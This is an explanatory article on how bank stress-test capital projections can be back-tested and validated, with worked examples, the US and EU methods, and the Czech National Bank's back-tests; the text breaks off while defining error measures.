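# Validating bank stress-test forecasts when the adverse scenario does not occur

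## What a bank stress test forecasts and why it is hard to check

A bank stress test calculates how much capital a bank would have left after a hypothetical recession that the test's designers specify. US supervisors began publishing results in 2009, during the financial crisis, and European supervisors followed soon after. Supervisors now test most large US and European banks every year or two to judge whether each bank could absorb heavy losses and keep lending. In the United States, the results also help set how much capital each bank must hold.

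A bank stress test projects how much capital banks would have in a hypothetical recession, which usually does not happen. In June 2026 the US Federal Reserve (2026) projected that the common equity of 32 large banks would fall from 12.8% of their risk-weighted assets to a low of 11.2% in a recession with unemployment at 10%. If unemployment stays well below 10% until the projection ends in early 2028, the ratios the banks report will be weak evidence on whether 11.2% was right, because their accounts for a mild year would look the same whether the true figure for that recession was 11% or 8%. Anyone validating the model therefore needs other evidence that could show the projection was wrong.

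### The capital ratio

Capital is what remains of a bank's assets after subtracting its debts. It belongs to the shareholders, and losses reduce it before depositors or other creditors lose anything. Regulators measure it in several ways, the strictest of which is common equity tier 1 (here "common equity"). This consists mainly of ordinary shares and retained profits and is the usual headline figure in a stress test. Total capital also includes instruments such as long-term debt that ranks behind a bank's other debts. At the end of 2025, the 32 American banks had a common equity ratio of 12.8% and a total capital ratio of 16.2%, so it matters which measure a comparison uses.

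Risk-weighted assets are the sum of a bank's assets, each multiplied by a weight for its riskiness. A company loan of 100 might count in full, a home mortgage of 100 as 50, and a safe government bond as nothing. The capital ratio is capital divided by this total.

Suppose a bank has common equity of 12 and risk-weighted assets of 100, giving a capital ratio of 12%. In the test it loses 6 on its loans and earns 3 from its ordinary business. Ignoring tax and dividends, its capital falls to 12 − 6 + 3 = 9. Its borrowers also become riskier, which raises its risk-weighted assets to 105. The projected ratio is 9 ÷ 105, or 8.6%. Most of the fall comes from the lost capital, since the ratio would have been 9.0% if risk-weighted assets had stayed at 100.

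Losses of 8 and income of 5 would have produced the same 9. A projected ratio can therefore be right even when both numbers behind it are wrong. This is a serious problem for real tests because the final figure is a small difference between large amounts. Over the full horizon of the 2026 American test, the Federal Reserve projected $719 billion of revenue after expenses, $635 billion of provisions for bad loans and about $83 billion of other losses, leaving a pre-tax profit of $1.2 billion. If the provisions were 10% too low, correcting them would lower the final ratio by about half a percentage point before tax, compared with a total projected fall of 1.6 points from the start to the worst quarter.

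### From scenario to projected ratio

The test starts with a scenario, which is a path over time for unemployment, output, house prices, interest rates and other economic variables. The baseline scenario is the path forecasters expect, and the adverse scenario is a hypothetical severe one. In the American adverse scenario for 2026, unemployment rises 5.5 percentage points to 10% and output falls 4.6% from peak to trough. House prices drop 30%, commercial property prices 39% and share prices 58%. The Federal Reserve (2026) stated that the scenarios "are not forecasts" when it published them in February.

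Satellite models then turn the economic path into projections of a bank's accounts. Each is a separate equation for one item, such as credit card losses or interest income. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Framework and Model Methodology* for the 2020 test describes how losses are projected on mortgages, credit cards, company loans and several other kinds of lending. The method multiplies three projections in each quarter: the probability that a borrower defaults, the share of the debt that the bank then loses, and the amount the borrower owes at that point. With a 2% probability of default, a 40% loss and a debt of 1,000, the expected loss is 8. For student loans and small-business loans, a simpler equation relates past write-offs directly to economic conditions. Most of the income side is also projected with equations, which cover 24 items of revenue and expense.

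A bank's capital falls when it sets money aside for expected loan losses, before borrowers stop paying. The American method assumes that this allowance always covers the next four quarters of projected losses, so the models must project 13 quarters of loan losses to produce nine quarters of accounts. The timing of losses has a large effect on the headline number, which is the lowest capital ratio on the projected path. In the 2026 test, the banks' combined ratio reaches its lowest point in the fourth quarter and is back at 12.7% by the ninth. A model that projected total losses correctly but placed them two quarters too late could still get the minimum wrong.

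The designers must also decide whether the balance sheet can change during the test. Under a static balance sheet, a bank's assets and liabilities keep their size and mix throughout. The European Union applies a strict version. Under *2027 EU-Wide Stress Test* (2026), a draft method from the European Banking Authority, which coordinates the EU test, a bank replaces each maturing loan with one of similar type, currency, credit quality and original maturity. It cannot count on a sale or share issue that was incomplete at the starting date, even if it had already signed the deal. A dynamic balance sheet lets the amounts change, for instance because the bank lends less in the slump. The American test allowed some such changes until 2020, when the Federal Reserve stopped including banks' business plans and began to hold their balances roughly constant.

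Assuming a static balance sheet makes banks easier to compare and avoids having to forecast how bank managers would react to the stress. It also means that the forecast will not match banks' real accounts. Loan balances at the American banks grew by around 10% in 2025, according to the Federal Reserve. A test that began at the end of 2024 with perfectly accurate loss rates (loan losses in a period as a percentage of loans outstanding) would still have underestimated losses in dollars, because the banks had more loans than the test assumed.

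The projected income and losses, after tax, dividends and some regulatory adjustments, give the capital for each period. Capital divided by risk-weighted assets gives the ratio, which is then compared with a minimum. For common equity the American minimum is 4.5%, and the lowest individual projection in 2026, for First Citizens, was 6.7%. On top of this minimum, banks face a buffer of at least 2.5% that depends partly on their own test results, under the Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026). The EU has no common pass mark, and supervisors use the results in their yearly review of each bank. In the latest completed EU exercise, the common equity ratio of 64 banks fell by 3.7 percentage points to 12% in the adverse scenario (EBA, 2025). Every bank stayed above the common equity requirement set by its own supervisor, according to the EBA's *2025 EU-wide stress test results*.

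### Who runs the models

The American and European tests follow the same steps but differ in ways that affect what a later comparison can show.

| | United States, 2026 | European Union, 2027 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the models | The Federal Reserve, using data from the banks | Each bank, within common limits; supervisors review the models and results |
| Horizon | Nine quarters | Three years, 2027 to 2029 |
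| Risk-weighted assets | Almost constant | For credit risk, cannot fall below the starting level but can rise |
| Dividends on ordinary shares | None | In line with the bank's declared policy |

The bank in the worked example would end at about 9.0% under the American treatment of risk-weighted assets, but could end at 8.6% under the European one.

American supervisors generally fit one model to data from many banks. The Federal Reserve's *2025 Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2025) states that two firms with the same portfolio get the same results for that portfolio. Using one set of equations makes it easier for a validator to examine them, but a mistake in, say, the link between unemployment and card losses affects every bank with a card business. Outsiders are getting a better view of these equations. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026)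 reports that the Federal Reserve Board voted 6–1 in September 2026 to take public comment on its scenarios and models every year. The Board will also average results over two years. This may make capital requirements steadier, but an average of projections from two different scenarios does not forecast anything that could happen to a bank.

In the EU each bank has its own models, so a validator faces dozens of them, and the common limits override some of their results. In the adverse scenario, a bank's net interest income is capped at its starting level, and a further deduction for bad loans is then applied. Banks must assume that no borrower who defaults recovers, and they must treat the whole scenario path as known in advance when they calculate expected credit losses. Banks don't have that knowledge in a real recession, so provisions are likely to appear earlier in the test than in actual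 accounts. The EBA chose several of these limits to be conservative. If a European projection later looks too pessimistic, the cause may be one of the limits rather than the bank's model.

### A forecast with a condition and no probability

Value-at-risk, another risk forecast that banks make, is much easier to check. It is a threshold that trading losses should exceed only with a stated probability. A 99% one-day value-at-risk of $10 million means the bank is forecast to lose more than $10 million on one trading day in a hundred, and each such day is called a breach. A year has about 250 trading days, so a correct model should produce 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 breaches a year on average, and anyone with the daily results can count them.

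The stated probability also shows how surprising a given count is. If breaches on different days are independent, the chance of exactly *k* breaches in a year is

C(250, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(250 − *k*),

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* days out of 250. A correct model has no breaches in about 8% of years and five or more in about 11%. It has ten or more in fewer than one year in a thousand, so a bank that counts ten has good reason to distrust its model. The check is far from perfect. A model that breaches on 2% of days, twice as often as it should, still shows four or fewer breaches in about 44% of years, and the count ignores how large each breach was. But new evidence arrives every trading day, and after a few years a poor model has little room to hide.

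A stress test gives a conditional forecast of what will happen to a bank if the economy follows a stated path, without claiming that it will. Suppose one model forecasts a capital ratio of 8.6% in the adverse scenario and a rival model forecasts 5%. The economy grows, and the bank reports 12.4%. Neither forecast was false, because the adverse scenario did not occur.

The forecast also comes without a probability. The Federal Reserve describes its 2026 projections as involving an outcome "more adverse than expected", which would fit a slump expected once in twenty years or once in two hundred. The published ratio is a single number with no range around it. Even if the scenario came true in every detail and the bank ended at 8.1% where the model had projected 8.6%, nobody could tell from the published figures whether a half-point error was a good result or a bad one. Having 32 banks in the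 test helps less than it might appear to, because they would all face the same recession and, in the American case, their results are projected mostly with the same equations.

A validator wants to know the estimation error, which is the difference between what a model projects for a given economic path and what would happen on that path. If the slump would have taken the bank with the projected 8.6% down to 7.1%, the model was too optimistic, with an estimation error of 1.5 percentage points. But if the slump does not occur and the bank reports 12.4%, the validator can observe only that the bank did 3.8 points better than projected, which makes the model look too pessimistic. The observed gap combines the estimation error with the effect of a milder economy, and here it has the opposite sign from the estimation error.

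Validators can start with a back-test, which compares a model's forecasts with what happened. This is possible because the equations can be run on any economic path, including one that has already occurred. To make the test fair, the validator uses an out-of-time window, a later period that was not used to build the model. For example, a modeller might fit a loan-loss equation to data up to 2015 and test it on 2016 to 2019.

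The trouble with that particular window is that American unemployment was about 5% or lower throughout, and the stress scenario has it at 10%. Consider two invented equations for a yearly loss rate in percent, where *u* is the unemployment rate:

- Equation A: 1.0 + 0.3 × (*u* − 4)
- Equation B: 1.0 + 0.2 × (*u* − 4) + 0.1 × (*u* − 4)²

With unemployment between 4% and 5%, the loss rates from equations A and B differ by at most 0.025 percentage points, and real loan losses are much too noisy for a back-test to detect that difference. At 10% unemployment, equation A gives a loss rate of 2.8% and equation B gives 5.8%. A bank with loans of 100 would lose an extra 3 in one year at that level if B were the true equation. In the worked example, the extra loss would reduce capital from 9 to 6 and the projected ratio from 8.6% to 5.7%.

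## Defining the error and choosing the standard

The gap between the projected and reported capital ratios combines several effects, which a validator has to separate before using the gap to judge a model. The validator also has to choose a standard, because a supervisor may want an unbiased forecast or a deliberately pessimistic one.

### Splitting the gap

Take an invented bank. The stress test projected a common equity ratio of 8.0% in the adverse scenario with a static balance sheet, and the bank ended the period at 12.0%. The validator has kept a copy of the model and runs it twice more. On the economic path that did occur, the model projects 11.0%. On that same path, and with the loans and other assets the bank actually held, it projects 10.5%. The gap then splits as follows:

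outcome − projection = scenario difference + balance-sheet effect + remainder

12.0 − 8.0 = (11.0 − 8.0) + (10.5 − 11.0) + (12.0 − 10.5)

4.0 = 3.0 − 0.5 + 1.5

The milder economy accounts for 3.0 points. The bank's growth subtracted 0.5 points because its risk-weighted assets grew faster than its capital. The other 1.5 points remain even when the model is given the actual economy and balance sheet.

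The remainder includes other things besides model error. The government may have supported borrowers, so that fewer defaulted than the unemployment rate would suggest. Managers may have issued shares or cut the dividend. A single large borrower may have survived by luck. The bank's accounts record share issues and dividends, so a validator can remove their effect. Suppose the bank issued shares worth 0.9 points of its ratio and paid dividends worth 1.1 points, and the test assumed neither. Without them the bank would have ended at 12.2%, so the remainder grows from 1.5 to 1.7 points. The effect of policy support is much harder to remove, since nobody observed how many borrowers would have defaulted without it.

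The remainder is the closest a validator can get to the estimation error, but it measures that error only on the path that occurred. The scenario difference doesn't reveal the error on the stress path, because it is the model's own estimate of how much the milder economy helped. Suppose the recession in the scenario would have left this bank's capital ratio 6 points lower than the mild years did. The re-runs would still give a scenario difference of 3.0 points and a remainder of 1.5. The projection of 8.0% would have been about 2 points too optimistic, but the remainder would make the model look 1.5 points too pessimistic.

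The split also depends on the order of the steps. If the validator puts in the actual balance sheet first and keeps the adverse scenario, the model might project 7.2%, because extra loans lower the projection more in a recession. The balance-sheet effect is then −0.8 and the scenario difference +3.3. Neither order is more correct, so a validator should state which one they used or average the two. The remainder is 1.5 either way, provided the validator makes both corrections before calculating it.

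All of this requires the model as it stood when the bank or supervisor made the projection. If someone has since re-estimated it on data from the intervening years, re-running it isn't a fair test. An outsider who has only the published ratio can't separate the parts. More than one part can also be bad at once. In the pre-2008 stress test of the US mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, both the model and the scenario were flawed.

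### Errors that cancel in the ratio

Even a remainder of zero is weak evidence for a model, because errors in losses and income can cancel. Suppose a bank starts with capital of 12 and risk-weighted assets of 100, which stay constant. Given the actual economy, the model projects losses of 4 and income of 5, but the bank loses 2 and earns 3. Projected and actual capital are both 13, so the remainder is zero.

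A model that overstates both losses and income can project the capital ratio correctly in good years because the two errors offset each other. In a recession, actual losses may rise faster than projected losses until both are 8, which removes the first error. If the model still projects income of 4 when the bank earns 2, it projects capital of 8 and the bank ends with 6. The model then overstates the capital ratio by 2 points, despite its perfect record in good years. A validator should therefore compare losses, income and risk-weighted assets with their outcomes separately before looking at the ratio.

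### Accuracy or caution

The validator then needs a standard for judging the error on each item. Economic forecasters usually want forecasts that are right on average, and treat overestimates and underestimates of the same size as equally bad. Some supervisors, however, want stress tests to overstate losses. Geršl and Seidler (2012) make the case for this caution in *How to Improve the Quality of Stress Tests through Backtesting*, drawing on their work on the Czech National Bank's models. They argue that even in the baseline scenario, a good stress-test model should project a lower capital ratio than banks later report.

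There are two arguments for erring on the high side when forecasting losses. The first is that modellers fit satellite models mostly to data from calm years, and the link between the economy and defaults can suddenly get worse in a crisis. The second is that a shortage of capital in a crisis harms public budgets, confidence in banks and the economy.

If a model fitted to calm years understates crisis losses, its central estimate is too low, and accuracy alone is a reason to raise it. The only reason to go above the best estimate is that underestimating losses does more harm than overestimating them.

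An exercise in the same paper helps to show the difference. Geršl and Seidler put themselves in the position of a forecaster in early 2008, with Czech data for 2003 to 2007. They fitted a simple equation for the share of company loans that default within a year:

default rate = 2.99 − 0.2 × GDP growth (both in percent)

With GDP growth of 5%, the equation gives a default rate of 2.0%. When GDP falls by 4.5%, roughly what happened in 2009, it gives 3.9%. In a conditional back-test using the actual path of GDP for 2008 to 2010, which included a recession, the equation projected that 8.8% of the loans would default over the three years. The actual figure was 11.2%.

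Adding one standard deviation of the default rate, about 1 percentage point, to every forecast raised the three-year figure by 3.1 points, to 11.9%. Of that increase, 2.4 points brought the forecast up to the actual figure, and 0.7 was a margin above it. A forecaster in 2008 could not have known this split. Geršl and Seidler also chose the size of the addition after the crisis, so the close match illustrates their argument without testing it. A constant addition also can't correct the timing errors, since actual defaults rose earlier and began to fall later than the equation projected.

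Accuracy in ordinary years may be a poor guide for choosing a model. Geršl, Jakubík and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamic Stress Testing*, warn that a satellite model with good forecasting scores can give unreasonable or impossible values in a stress scenario. They add that, because the test covers only a few years, a modeller may reasonably choose a model that scores worse but responds sooner to a shock.

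### How large the margin should be

If a shortfall is penalized more heavily than a surplus, the size of the margin depends on how much more heavily. Let *L* be the actual loss, *x* the forecast, and *F*(*x*) the probability that *L* is no higher than *x*. Suppose the penalty is 4 for each unit by which *L* exceeds *x* and 1 for each unit by which *L* falls below *x*.

Now raise the forecast by one small unit. With probability 1 − *F*(*x*) the loss lies above the forecast, and the change saves 4. With probability *F*(*x*) it lies below, and the change costs 1. Raising the forecast pays as long as

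4 × (1 − *F*(*x*)) > *F*(*x*),

that is, until *F*(*x*) reaches 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8. The best forecast is therefore the 80th percentile of losses, the level that losses exceed one time in five. With equal costs it would be the median, and with a ratio of nine to one the 90th percentile. The rule is a standard one in forecasting. *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals* (2018), a study of call centres, uses it for cases where too low a forecast of calls costs more than too high a one.

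For the bank in the earlier worked example, the test projected losses of 6, income of 3 and a capital ratio of 8.6%. Suppose the possible losses in that recession follow a normal distribution with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. The 80th percentile is 6 + 0.84 × 2 = 7.7. Using this more cautious figure lowers the projected ratio by 1.6 points, to about 7.0%.

The best forecast also depends on how the penalty grows with the size of the miss. If the penalty grows with the square of the miss, still weighted four to one, the best forecast is an expectile, a kind of average that gives extra weight to losses above it. In this example the expectile is 7.1. The margin is smaller than before because large overshoots are now heavily penalised too. The mathematics does not determine the four-to-one ratio or how the penalty grows. A supervisor has to choose both, by judging how bad a bank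 failure is compared with a bank that holds idle capital and perhaps lends less, before anyone can say how cautious a model ought to be.

### The Czech back-tests

Geršl and Seidler also back-tested the Czech National Bank's whole stress-testing framework. The central bank has stress-tested the country's banks since 2003, and its 2009 rebuild of the method prompted the back-test. Geršl and Seidler said they knew of no other systematic, public back-test of a stress-testing method.

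The study applied the new method to past data, producing one-year forecasts for 19 quarters, from the end of 2004 to the middle of 2009. The forecast for the last quarter of 2007, for example, started from the banks' accounts at the end of 2006 and used the central bank's economic forecast of January 2007. These forecasts all used baseline scenarios, and the main result concerns the total capital ratio of the whole banking sector. The study then repeated the forecasts with the economic path that did occur, which removes the difference between the assumed and actual economic conditions.

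| Period | Average size of error, forecast economy (points) | Average size of error, actual economy (points) | Average direction, forecast economy | Average direction, actual economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2009 | 1.6 | 1.5 | −10.8% | −8.8% |
| 2004–2005 | 1.0 | 0.9 | −1.7% | +1.9% |
| 2005–2006 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −6.5% | −1.3% |
| 2006–2007 | 1.6 | 1.1 | −13.1% | −7.1% |
| 2007–2008 | 2.1 | 2.0 | −17.2% | −16.3% |
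| 2008–2009 | 1.9 | 2.5 | −15.3% | −20.0% |

The direction columns show the average of (projection − actual) ÷ actual, so a negative number means the model projected too little capital on average. Over the whole period, the typical error was 1.6 percentage points, such as a projection of 11.4% when the banks reported 13%. The model met the standard of caution but forecast poorly. Geršl and Seidler put the typical error at about 1.8 standard deviations. If they mean standard deviations of the capital ratio itself, projecting the period's average every quarter would have been more accurate.

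They conclude that errors in the economic forecast explain only a small part of the miss, since replacing the forecast with actual economic data reduces the typical error only from 1.6 to 1.5 points. However, using actual data reduced the error by 0.5 points in 2006–2007 and increased it by 0.6 points in 2008–2009. The error increased in the later period because the central bank's forecast for the Czech economy had been too optimistic, which partly offset its model's overly pessimistic predictions for banks.

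The model's forecasts also became more pessimistic at longer horizons. Given actual economic conditions, the model understated the capital ratio by an average of 6.5% two quarters ahead and 11.7% six quarters ahead. Stress tests usually cover two or three years, so a one-year back-test may understate how pessimistic the full projection is.

Most of the individual errors lowered the forecast capital ratio, so they added up instead of cancelling. The model overpredicted lending growth and defaults, which inflated risk-weighted assets. It also overstated loan losses and understated income, which the central bank had simply assumed to be 90% of the average for the previous two years. Geršl and Seidler attribute 65% of the error in the ratio to risk-weighted assets and 35% to capital. Their earlier account, in the Czech National Bank's *Financial Stability Report 2009/2010* (2010), has identical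 errors for the capital ratio but describes the two contributions as balanced. Neither version explains the change, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact shares.

The bad-loan forecasts show why the separate items matter. Replacing the forecast economic conditions with the actual ones cut the typical error in the share of bad loans from 1.3 to 0.8 percentage points for companies, but raised it from 0.7 to 0.9 for households. The error in the economic forecast had made the household model look more accurate than it was.

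The 19 quarters of overlapping one-year forecasts contain only roughly five years of independent evidence, mostly from years of growth. The back-test was also not a true out-of-time test, because the central bank designed the method in 2009, after nearly all of those quarters. It also used the back-test to help set one parameter, the share of bad loans that banks write off or sell each quarter. The best fit was 20%, but the central bank deliberately kept 15%, which raises a projected bad-loan share from 9% to about 10%.

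#### What the central bank changed

Geršl and Seidler judged that the errors were in the right direction but too large, and the central bank recalibrated. It had counted a company as in default when a payment was 30 days late, although the usual definition is 90 days. The largest banks' own estimates of default confirmed that the central bank's were far too high, especially for companies. In 2010 the central bank moved to 90 days but kept its estimates somewhat above the banks'. By 2012, according to Geršl and colleagues, it was explicitly adding this margin to the model's projected default rate.

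The central bank also made the share of a defaulted loan that a bank loses depend on the economy. For company loans, this share started at 45% and rose 5 points for each percentage point that GDP growth fell below the baseline. For consumer loans it rose with unemployment, and for mortgages it rose as house prices fell.

For income, the Czech National Bank replaced the fixed percentage with an equation and then subtracted one standard deviation of past income growth. The results were close to those of the old rule, so the new projections probably kept much of the old pessimism about income. Oddly, projected income in the equation rises after bad loans increase, because the modellers treated growth in bad loans as a sign that banks were charging more for risk. In the harshest of the 2010 scenarios, income grew by 14.3% in the first year, slightly more than in the baseline, before falling by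 36.3% in the second. Other terms in the equation may explain this, but a validator should ask about any model in which a crisis at first raises income, since the extra income would offset loan losses in the capital ratio.

#### The recession of 2009

The 2009 recession allowed a rougher check of the central bank's published projections. In June 2009 the bank had published a baseline and two stress scenarios. GDP that year was close to the stress scenarios, while interest rates, inflation and the exchange rate stayed nearer the baseline. Loan losses were lower than in any of the three scenarios. In June the central bank had expected the banking sector to end the year with a capital ratio of 11.3%, according to Finance.cz's *Czech stress tests find little need for new capital*, but the ratio was 13.41% at the end of November, according to the Czech National Bank's *Banks are able to withstand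 an economic deterioration*.

Losses were lower than projected because the assumptions about loans were cautious, but the central bank attributed the high capital ratio chiefly to banks keeping their 2008 profits instead of paying them out. Keeping profits is a management action, so a validator who attributed the whole gap of about 2 points to the model's caution would overestimate that caution.

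### Can a cautious forecast be wrong?

Without a numerical limit on pessimism, a model that projected the collapse of every bank every year would pass the Czech standard. Under that standard, better results than projected mean that the margin is working, and worse results mean that it should have been larger. Geršl and Seidler say that the overstatement should stay within a reasonable range, but they leave the range to later research.

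The forecaster should state the central estimate and the margin separately, before the outcome is known. For the bank in the worked example, the forecaster would publish a central loss of 6 and a cautious loss of 7.7, labelled as the 80th percentile. A validator can then check whether losses on the path that occurred scatter evenly around the central estimates and exceed the cautious ones about one time in five. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) quotes a similar demand by the statistician Gneiting, that forecasters name in advance the cost function or the target, such as a mean or a percentile.

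Counting the years in which losses exceed the cautious figure would reveal very little on its own. If that figure is the 80th percentile, losses will stay below it in all of five independent years with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Five years without a miss are therefore consistent with both a margin of the right size and one that is far too large.

The size of each miss adds information. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) explains how to match the scoring rule to the declared target, so that forecasters score best by giving an honest figure. For an 80th percentile, a suitable rule gives a penalty of 4 for each unit of loss above the forecast and 1 for each unit below. If losses in the example follow the assumed bell curve, a forecast of 7.7 has an average penalty of 2.8. The central forecast of 6, which includes no margin, averages 4.0. An extremely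 cautious forecast of 12 averages 6.0, which is worse than having no margin even though the rule penalizes underprediction four times as heavily.

The Czech changes made this kind of check easier because an explicit addition to the default rate can be subtracted to recover the central estimate. When the central bank counted defaults at 30 days, the caution was built into the data and nobody could subtract it from the forecast. In June 2009 the bank had also said that its projected losses could be read as an upper estimate for the year, so readers knew the direction of the margin in advance, but not its size.

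A supervisor who wants a particular degree of caution should specify it for the final capital ratio, because cautious estimates of each component can combine into a more cautious result than intended. Suppose, for example, that a modeller sets company losses, household losses, income and market losses each at a cautious 80th percentile. If the four are independent and equally uncertain, the combined result lies at about the 95th percentile. If they always move together, it stays at the 80th. In a recession, it probably lies somewhere between the two.

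A test that looks for errors in only one direction can pass models that overstate risk. This is true even for value-at-risk forecasts, which are much easier to test than stress-test forecasts. Under the "traffic light" test used by the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, a 99% one-day value-at-risk model is in the green zone if it has no more than four breaches in 250 trading days. Gross, Kruger and Toerien (2025), in *Standard and Stressed Value at Risk Forecasting Using Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, compared 13 models on American share prices from 1991 to 2020, with 7,286 daily forecasts from each. At a 1% breach rate, each model should have had about 73 breaches, but the highest count was 21 and three models had none.

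All 13 models passed the traffic-light test but failed Kupiec's test, which rejects a model for too few breaches as well as too many and here would have accepted anything from 50 to 94. The study is weak evidence about the models, because Gross and colleagues compared one-day losses with a ten-day value-at-risk. They multiplied the one-day figure by the square root of ten to get the ten-day one, so the thresholds were about three times too high for one-day losses. But this mismatch makes the result about the traffic-light test clearer, because the test passed forecasts that were too cautious by a factor of about three.

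They also ranked the models by the average distance between each day's threshold and that day's return, to penalise excess capital. This has the problem that Gneiting's rule is meant to prevent, because a score suited to forecasts of a typical day rewards understating risk when the forecast is supposed to describe a bad day. The best model had an average distance of 0.069, while daily returns had a standard deviation of only 0.011, so a forecast of zero risk every day would have scored far better than any of the 13 models.

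For stress tests, the most worrying evidence in this literature is that models that are cautious in calm years can underestimate risk in a crisis. Gross and colleagues cite O'Brien and Szerszeń, who found that large US banks' value-at-risk models had few breaches before and after the 2008 crisis. During the crisis, breaches were clustered and far more frequent than the models predicted. A back-test confined to the calm years would have made those models look too cautious.

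## Testing capital forecasts on later years

Most of the work in back-testing a capital forecast is deciding which data, banks and economic path to use. Several of these decisions can make a poor model look good. Their order also matters, because later steps cannot correct earlier mistakes.

### Freezing the model and the data

The validator saves both the model and the data on the forecast date, because statistical offices revise GDP for years afterwards and banks correct their accounts. As a quick check, the validator can rerun the saved model and compare the result with the projection on file. If the projection on file is 8.0% and the rerun gives 8.3%, something has changed since the forecast date.

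The forecast horizon makes it easy to use data from after the forecast date by accident. Suppose a modeller fits a one-year-ahead model to data up to the end of 2013 and tests it on outcomes from 2014. The forecast for March 2014 starts from March 2013, but the model was fitted to data from the following nine months as well. The first outcome that tests the model fairly is the one for December 2014, because its forecast starts from December 2013, when the fitting data ends.

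Forecasters who use AI language models face a harder version of this problem, because a model's training data may include the outcome. *FinForesight* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that search for evidence and then make financial forecasts, requires all evidence to have been public by the forecast date. It also accounts for when each model's training data end, since memory of earlier events can look like forecasting skill. If a model's errors rise sharply for events after its training data end, memory probably explains part of its earlier accuracy.

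### Keeping a later window untouched

The out-of-time window must not influence any modelling choice, including which variables to use and which candidate model to keep. A modeller who tries ten versions on the window and reports the best one has in effect used the window for fitting. One symptom is that errors on the window shrink with each revision while errors on new data stay the same.

Many machine-learning studies split their data at random, which is a weaker test than using data from later years. In *Predicting Bank Distress in Europe*, an EBA staff paper, Malikkidou and Strohbach (2025) built models to warn of trouble at large European banks. They trained the models on a random 80% of the quarterly bank records from 2017 to mid-2022, then tested them on the other 20% and on later records, from the third quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2023.

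The random split can put a bank's March and September accounts in the training data and its June accounts in the test set. Accounts change slowly, so a model can do well on June just by matching the bank to its neighbouring quarters. Malikkidou and Strohbach also used the random test set to decide how to balance their training data, so the later window was the only test data they had not used to build the model.

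Test results also depend on the years chosen. Models usually fit the data used to build them better than they fit new data, so if errors are smaller in the later years, those years were probably easier to forecast. A validator should also check how much milder unemployment and other variables were in those years than in the stress scenario. Because of this gap, some researchers test forecasts on the 2007–2009 crisis.

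### Choosing the economic path

The validator can give the model either the economic path that occurred or the one forecasters expected at the time. In the Czech back-tests, errors in the economic forecast sometimes hid errors in the bank models, so running the test both ways is worthwhile.

In *Solving a Decade-Old Blind Spot in Bank Capital Models*, Sharma (2026), who works on model risk at Citi, proposes a dual back-test to separate errors in the scenario from errors in the bank's models. Sharma presents the approach as new, but Geršl and Seidler made much the same comparison for Czech banks in 2012.

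The back-test on the actual path is more relevant to a stress test, because the scenario supplies the economic conditions and nobody has to predict them. But it can't show that a model gives early warning, because the model's inputs include the year's actual unemployment rate. To claim early warning, modellers need to show good results on the expected path.

### Mergers, new capital and failed banks

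A merger can produce a large forecast error even when the model is sound. Suppose a bank has capital of 12 and risk-weighted assets of 100, and the model correctly projects that its ratio would stay at 12% without a merger. During the year, the bank absorbs another with capital of 4 and risk-weighted assets of 50. The combined ratio is 16 ÷ 150, or 10.7%, so the forecast looks 1.3 points too high. Validators usually correct for this by adding the two banks' accounts together at the forecast date and running the model on the combined bank. If a validator has forgotten this step, the largest errors will cluster at banks whose assets jumped within a single quarter.

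As in the earlier split of the gap, the validator needs to correct for new capital by removing share issues and dividends that the test had not assumed. Skipping this correction especially understates the accuracy of good models, because banks in trouble tend to raise capital. A model that correctly projected the trouble will look too pessimistic once the new shares have restored the ratio.

Failed banks cause the most serious distortion, because they have no ratio to report at the end of the year and easily drop out of the data. Suppose a model projects 10% for each of 100 banks. Of these, 95 survive with a ratio of 10.5%, and five fail after falling to 1%. The results depend heavily on whether the validator keeps the failures:

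| | All 100 banks | 95 survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Average actual ratio | 10.0% | 10.5% |
| Average error (projection − actual) | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Average size of error | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Root mean square error | 2.1 | 0.5 |

Judged only on the survivors, the model looks slightly too pessimistic and very consistent. Raising all the projections by half a point to correct for this would make them too optimistic. It is better to keep each failed bank in the test, using either its last reported ratio or an estimate of its remaining capital when the authorities closed it. The last reported ratio is often too high, because a failing bank may not yet have recognised all its losses.

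Dropping failed banks from the training data can make a model underestimate how much a recession raises loan losses. Suppose every bank loses 1% of its loans in a normal year. In a recession, 90% of banks lose 4% and survive, while the other 10% lose 12% and fail. The recession raises the average loss rate from 1% to 4.8%, an increase of 3.8 points. A modeller who sees only the survivors would estimate an increase of 3 points, about a fifth too low. No back-test on survivors would reveal this error, because the failed banks are missing from both the forecasts and the outcomes.

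### Overlapping forecasts and a simple rival

A validator who makes one-year-ahead forecasts every quarter gets four times as many errors to study as one who makes them once a year, but the errors are not independent. The forecasts for March and June 2015 have three quarters in common, and a surprise in any one quarter affects four forecasts.

If quarterly surprises are independent and equally large, errors one quarter apart have a correlation of 0.75, errors two quarters apart 0.5, and errors three quarters apart 0.25. For eight consecutive quarters, the variance of the average error, as a multiple of the variance of a single error, is

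(8 + 2 × (7 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.25)) ÷ 8² = 0.42.

About 2.4 independent errors would give the same precision. The validator can keep one forecast per year, which wastes some data, or keep them all and widen the error margins. Long runs of errors with the same sign alongside very narrow margins suggest that someone has treated the quarters as independent. Adding thousands of banks helps little because their data cover the same few years.

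The errors also need something to be compared with. The simplest rival is a no-change forecast, under which each bank's ratio in a year's time equals its ratio today. Managers and regulators both steer capital ratios, so in calm years they move slowly and this forecast is hard to beat. One common measure of skill is

1 − (model's root mean square error ÷ no-change root mean square error).

If a model's error is 1.2 points and the no-change forecast's error is 1.0, the model has a skill of −0.2. That would be reason to reject a model meant to forecast ordinary years. For a stress-test model it is a reason for concern but not enough to reject it, because a model that is sensitive to bad news can be less accurate when there isn't any. The no-change forecast will fail badly in a recession, so beating it in a calm period is weak evidence that a model would forecast well in a recession.

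### Measuring the errors

Four measures cover most of what a validator needs. For a set of forecasts *f* and outcomes *a*:

- Bias is the average of *f* − *a*. It shows whether the forecasts are too high or too low overall.
- Mean absolute error is the average size of *f* − *a*, ignoring its sign.
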